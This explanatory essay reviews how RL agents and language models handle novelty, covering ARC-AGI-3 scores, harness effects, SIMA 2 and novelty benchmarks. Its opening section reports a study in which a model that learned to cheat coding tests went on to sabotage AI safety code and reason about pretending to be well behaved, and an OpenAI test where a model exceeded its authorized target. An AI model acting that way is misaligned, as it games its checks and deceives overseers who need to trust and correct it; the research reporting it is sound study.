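Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested what happens when training rewards cheating (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*). The researchers chose programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be exploited. For example, a program could exit with a success signal before the tests ran. They first gave a model information about such tricks, mostly through invented documents, and then trained it on these tasks with reinforcement learning.

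At about the time the model learned to cheat on programming tasks, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, in ways that training had not rewarded. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. In half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be well behaved.

Anthropic then applied ordinary safety training based on conversations. Afterwards, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when working as an agent with tools. Its good behaviour, too, depended on how closely the new situation resembled the training.

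In a further comparison, the researchers kept the tasks and reward the same but added a sentence to the training instructions saying that exploiting the tests was acceptable here. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers think the model had associated cheating with being a dishonest kind of agent, which it could have learned from text, and that permission removed the association. If they are right, a reward's effect in new situations depends partly on what the model already associates with the rewarded action, whereas a network that starts from random weights has no such associations.

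The experiment shows that a flaw in the reward can affect a model's behaviour far outside the tasks where it occurs. It can't show how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers chose exploitable tasks and taught the model about the tricks. Companies have begun to test related behaviour directly. OpenAI reports that in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases, while its successor GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI designed the test itself, and the result doesn't show which part of the training made the difference.

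### SIMA 2 in games it had not played

SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, is an agent that follows instructions in video games, such as to gather wood or find a campfire. It is built on DeepMind's Gemini language model, sees only the screen, and acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse. DeepMind trained it on recordings of people playing, with descriptions of what they were doing, and then with reinforcement learning.

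DeepMind tested it in games that were absent from this training, including the Viking survival game ASKA and MineDojo, a research version of Minecraft. It followed instructions in these games considerably better than the original SIMA did. As an example, DeepMind describes an agent using what it learned about mining in one game to harvest in another. Gemini's pre-training very likely included a lot of text about Minecraft, though, so the agent probably knew about that game even though it had not practised it.

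SIMA 2 can also improve in a new game without human recordings. Gemini proposes tasks and estimates how well the agent did, and the resulting experience trains the next version. The agent thus adapts through further training, which relies on Gemini to judge success correctly in a game that may also be new to Gemini. DeepMind notes that the agent still has trouble with long tasks, precise movements and remembering earlier events.

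### ARC-AGI-3

A stricter test has to use games that nobody could have read about. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced such a test for the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning benchmarks. Each environment is a small turn-based game without instructions, so the agent has to find out what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden. People can solve all the games without special preparation.

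Scores depend on how many actions the agent needs. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the launch rules scored a level as

(human actions / agent's actions)²,

with a maximum of 1 and more weight on later levels. An agent that takes 40 actions where a person takes 20 gets 25%. The human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. A low score can therefore mean that the agent finished slowly, not that it failed.

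When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.50%, after a rescoring in April. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one set-up and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the second set-up, at its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In its notes, it turned each game into a compact list of objects, positions and rules, then planned several moves ahead in its own shorthand.

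### What the harness supplies

The two September scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same interface, and the model chooses which written notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses older parts of a long session. OpenAI designed these features for its own models, though not specifically for this test.

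| Reasoning setting for GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra did better with no extra reasoning than with the maximum amount under the Standard harness. Memory probably explains the difference. A player who has worked out that a lever rotates a bridge still needs to know this 50 moves later. A model that loses its earlier reasoning has to write down the right facts in time or rediscover them, which takes more actions. The agent at the two doors had a much smaller version of the same problem.

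GPT-5.6 Sol had already shown the same effect. In one game where no leading model got past the first level under the official harness, it solved all six levels when it kept its reasoning, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that its overall score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%. That is nearly a fivefold increase, not the tripling in OpenAI's title, so the two figures may not cover the same games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Under the same Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

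François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, considers it fair to use general settings available to any customer, but not harnesses built with knowledge of the benchmark. For example, in an experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% in a game the harness's designers knew and 0% in one they didn't. The designers had solved the first game for it. Strands Agents reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its general-purpose harness, compared with the official 30.16%. This is the vendor's own figure, and its agent could write and run code, which the human participants could not.

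Newer models have caught up with Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00% in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list gives one score per model and doesn't name the harness, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the adapter run. *ARC Prize 2026*, a news article by Faisal (2026), gives Standard scores of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon. If these are right, the best models still have real difficulty managing their own notes in an unfamiliar game.

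### Why the score does not isolate reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of the rise from 0.50%, since it can reward exploring, testing a guess and changing course. But ARC Prize tests finished products, and between March and September the companies may also have changed the pre-training, the model size and the way the models handle long sessions. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment.

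The games may also have become more familiar. ARC Prize's hidden games protect against memorised solutions, but the public ones show what the hidden ones are like, and a company can build thousands of similar games for training. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and hasn't explained the model's gain. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic used. If he is right, the hidden games could be comparable to unseen levels from a familiar generator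 in the earlier maze experiments.

A controlled test would compare several versions of one pre-trained model, some trained with reinforcement learning on interactive games and some not. All would run in the same harness and play new games whose designers had not seen the training set. Only the companies have the models and training records to run this test at the largest scale. Smaller studies such as *Paying Less Generalization Tax* can make the comparison properly, but with far simpler models and environments than those that produced Astra's score.

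## Why the novelty that agents handle is often simple

Crossing mud and facing a boxer who has turned red are different kinds of new situation, so the table below sorts the main studies by what differed between training and test. "Dynamics" covers physical properties such as friction or a patient's metabolism. "Rules" covers what leads to what, such as which objects combine or how much a king is worth. "Actions" covers cases where the agent had different actions or had to learn what its actions did by trying them.

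| Study | Appearance | Layout | Dynamics | Goal | Rules | Actions | Same generator? | Could it adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues, unseen levels | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | Yes | By memory, in the mazes |
| Langosco and colleagues, moved coin | | ✓ | | | | | One setting changed | No |
| Blüml and colleagues, altered Atari | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | | No | No |
| GERS, simulated bodies | | | ✓ | | | | Same range as validation | No |
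| Kwon and colleagues, new patients | | | ✓ | | | | Same simulator | Only with the added filter |
| Stooke and colleagues, XLand | | ✓ | | ✓ | | | Mostly | Within the episode |
| Bauer and colleagues, AdA | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | Mostly | Over several trials |
| Kinetix | | ✓ | ✓ | | | | No, but the same parts | By further training, in some tests |
| OpenAI, robot hand | | | ✓ | | | | No | By memory |
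| Kumar and colleagues, A1 | | ✓ | ✓ | | | | No | From recent movement |
| Lee, Miki and colleagues, ANYmal | | ✓ | ✓ | | | | No | From recent movement |
| Chu and colleagues, cards and streets | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | Rules changed by hand | Several attempts |
| SIMA 2, unfamiliar games | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | No | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-3 | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Unknown | Throughout the game |

New goals and new actions are the rarest kinds of novelty in the table. Eleven of the 14 rows have a new layout, but only four have a new goal. The agent is told the goal in three of those four, and has to work it out only in ARC-AGI-3. Two rows have new actions, and both are about language models. Among the agents that started from random weights, only those in XLand had new goals, and these were expressed in the same vocabulary as the training goals.

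### New to the agent, familiar to its developers

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) distinguishes situations that are new only to a system from those that are also new to its developers, and calls the ability to handle the latter developer-aware generalization. For example, a developer might see an agent lose to a frozen opponent in Pong and add opponents that freeze at random moments to the training games. An agent trained on those games may then beat an opponent that freezes at a moment the agent never encountered in training. That situation is new to the agent, but the developer already knew that opponents can freeze.

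Chollet also grades generalization by its breadth. Local generalization means handling new cases of a known task. Broad generalization means handling a wide range of related tasks, including some that the developers didn't foresee. Extreme generalization means handling tasks that share only abstract similarities with earlier ones. He classes success on unseen CoinRun levels as local, since developers can sample the level generator as often as they like.

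Kirk and colleagues' criticism of such generators is more practical. If a random seed determines everything about a level, a researcher can't ask for the same level with twice as many enemies. A seed determines at least part of each level in 21 of the 55 environments they surveyed. Training on nearly all the levels and testing on a few held-out seeds checks for little more than memorisation, though they still prefer this to testing on the training levels.

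Seeds also make it hard to show that a test is new in a particular way. To test whether a block-stacking agent can build a new arrangement from familiar steps, or a taller tower than any in training, researchers must control what the training levels contain. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend environments in which the researcher sets the important features and a generator fills in the rest.

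### What designers can build and score

New physics is harder to build than a new layout or colour because it requires a simulator with adjustable parameters. To test a new goal, designers need a way to tell the agent what the goal is, as the example of the hidden bit showed. The goal column is therefore empty partly because of designers' habits and partly because the tests are zero-shot.

A test also needs a solution and a way to score it. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such tests for language-model agents that work through a computer's command line. Their program, AGNI, analyzes a successful run to find an unstated assumption behind it, for example that a certain folder is writable. It then makes the folder read-only without telling the agent and leaves the task unchanged. It keeps the new version only if the original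 solution now fails and an adapted one works.

The table gives success rates before and after such changes on three sets of tasks.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% → 75% | 93% → 72% | 89% → 80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 95% → 62% | 65% → 40% | 76% → 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89% → 74% | 70% → 49% | 66% → 54% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% → 29% | 53% → 18% | 28% → 13% |
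| Average of seven models | 84% → 53% | 64% → 38% | 56% → 40% |

GPT-5.4-mini did better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the ordinary Endless Terminals tasks but worse on the altered ones, so performance on familiar tasks does not reliably predict performance on altered versions. Telling the agents what had changed recovered a substantial part of the lost performance. Agents had often seen evidence of the change but failed to work out its cause. Weaker agents tended to repeat what wasn't working and then give up.

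The size of these losses depends on how AGNI selects its tests. It targets something the solution needs, so the results don't show how often an ordinary software update would defeat an agent. GPT-5.5 also designed the changes, and AGNI discarded any that GPT-5.5 never managed to solve. Changes that GPT-5.5 couldn't think of or couldn't handle are therefore missing, which also gives that model an advantage in the comparison. (The seven models did not include GPT-6 Astra.)

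### Tests that the agents' developers could not see

From 2019 to 2023, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, explain that it aimed to hide the novelty from both agents and their developers. Six teams designed tests and ten designed agents, and the two groups were kept separate. By the end, every agent had to deal with eight types of novelty in three domains, such as Monopoly or Angry Birds, and in a military one. Holder and colleagues illustrate the types with chess.

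| Type | Example in chess |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares |
| Interactions | A piece that captures another also disappears |
| Environment | Every third turn, all pieces move forward a square |
| Goals | A player wins by capturing one piece of each type |
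| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

"Actions" here means what other players do, so this type doesn't fill the empty column in the first table. The test environments also covered the early types best. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports that a Monopoly simulator covered the first three types and that a benchmark based on Minecraft had results only for new objects. Its own test uses Angry Birds and covers all eight types. It combines each novelty with five physical scenarios, such as rolling and falling, and the player can't solve a task by avoiding the change. People did far better than the artificial agents, and the agents that did adapt usually took longer than people.

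Results from Monopoly show that it is hard to judge in advance which novelty is simple. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports an independent evaluation of an agent that plans its moves. The agent played series of 100 games against three standard opponents, and the evaluators changed the game partway through each series. Four equally good players would each win 25% of games. This agent won 76% before any change and the following shares afterward.

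| What was new | "Easy" changes | "Medium" changes | "Hard" changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A class of things | 71% | 65% | 29% |
| An attribute | 70% | 94% | 62% |
| A representation | 75% | 78% | 82% |

The labels fit the results only in the first row. Detecting changes more often didn't always lead to more wins, either. The agent detected hard changes of representation in 32% of cases and won 82% of games, while it detected hard changes of attribute in 75% of cases and won 62%.

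Holder and colleagues report similar lessons from the programme as a whole. Good performance after a change did not depend directly on detecting it, and some agents were unaffected because their method never used the detail that changed. The same change can therefore be simple for one agent and hard for another. Holder and colleagues also found no clear way to measure a task's difficulty beforehand. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) defines the eight types formally but leaves open which are hard for which agents.

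### A swapped key and a safe patch of lava

The Monopoly agent planned with a model of the game. Holder and colleagues consider reinforcement learning poorly suited to sudden changes because it typically needs millions of iterations. In *NovGrid*, Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of such a change in a small grid world where the agent has to open a door with one of two keys. After a PPO agent had trained for 500,000 steps, the other key became the right one. The agent's reward fell to only 0.05 above that of a random agent. It kept learning, but its reward took about 300,000 more steps to settle again, at about 0.8, slightly lower than before the change.

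NovGrid sorts changes by their effect on the best solution. A barrier makes the solution longer, for example when a door starts to need two keys. A shortcut makes it shorter, and a delta, such as the swapped key, leaves its length the same. The agent's goal, set of actions and observation format stay fixed, although an action may have a new effect. Balloch and colleagues left goal changes to later work because they overlap with research on learning many tasks.

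Agents that learn from reward have particular trouble finding new shortcuts. In Balloch (2024), *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, lava that used to kill the agent became safe to cross. The old route still earned its usual reward, so nothing in the agent's experience indicated that a better one had opened. Some exploration methods led the agent to the shortcut, but others never did. Dreamer, which learns a model of its world and practises inside it, also never found the shortcut, although it had adapted to a swapped key faster than PPO. A test that measured only whether the agent still reached the goal would count Dreamer as having handled the change.

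### Surviving cues and borrowed knowledge

Agents can also pass a test because the cue they rely on still works after the change. Running right still worked in ordinary unseen CoinRun levels, but PPO's cue in Pong stopped working when the opponent was frozen. This supports the idea that agents learn the simplest cue that earns the reward and handle any novelty that leaves it intact. However, which cue is simplest is hard to predict. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, agents that differed only in their random seed developed different preferences.

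Shaping might also narrow what agents can handle by supplying knowledge they would otherwise have to discover. ARC Prize argues that when a system has task-specific knowledge that people lack, its score measures how cleverly the developers encoded that knowledge. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava mazes, for example, used a shortest-path potential, so the program had already worked out the safe route. If the lava became harmless, as in Balloch's test, the same shaping terms would still guide the agent the long way round.

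This explanation has the weakest support of those given here, as there is little direct evidence that shaping has this effect. The benefit of Park and colleagues' late distance bonus fits the idea, but the gains from GERS don't, and neither experiment is conclusive. Fu and colleagues' robot learned its gaits with only three reward terms, but they did not test whether it coped with more kinds of ground than a robot trained with ten.

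Selective publication may also make agents look better or worse at handling novelty than they are. Researchers presenting a new method have reason to show what it can do, as OpenAI did with the rubber glove and the toy giraffe, while those presenting a new test need agents to fail it. Langosco and colleagues and Blüml and colleagues both chose tests with that in mind. We can't tell from these examples how many trials went unreported. Independent evaluation, as in SAIL-ON, helps, but Holder and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the tests secret makes the results harder for reviewers to verify.

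### Why familiar parts can still make a hard problem

It may be unfair to call a test simple because it is made from familiar parts. An environment with eight settings, each with ten values, has 100 million combinations, so an agent that trains on a million of them has seen at most 1%. Handling the rest can take skill. Yuan and colleagues' language model needed separate training to combine operations it already knew, and the XLand agent that built one ramp failed at a task that required several.

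A wide enough training range may also be all that deployment requires. ANYmal crossed mud after training only on rigid ground. An engineer who wants a robot to carry loads over rough ground has little reason to care whether it generalizes in Chollet's stronger sense. An agent that handles everything may not be a sensible goal, since Kirk and colleagues point out that improving generalization in some settings could harm it in others.

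People also draw on earlier experience, as Chollet accepts. Gamage and colleagues use the example of a cyclist who slows down and brakes gently on a wet road. Most cyclists have slipped on something before, so for them too the wet road is a new combination of familiar things. Similarly, the recoloured boxer looks trivial to people only because they have spent their lives seeing others in different clothes.

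Varied training might only give an agent a large stock of familiar situations, or it might also teach the agent to notice when something is wrong and look for another approach. Singh and colleagues trained agents on altered tasks, and the agents then did better on held-out ones. But the same program generated both sets of tasks, so either possibility could explain the improvement.

A better test would leave a whole kind of change out of training. AGNI's changes affect what the agent observes, how it can act, what it is permitted to do, or how the environment responds. One group of agents could train on three of these kinds, while a control group spends the same amount of training on unaltered tasks. After training ended, an outside team would write tests of the fourth kind. If varied training only makes more situations familiar, both groups should lose about the same amount of performance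 on those tests. If the first group lost clearly less, and this held when each of the four kinds was left out in turn, that would be good evidence that the agents had learned something about dealing with change itself.
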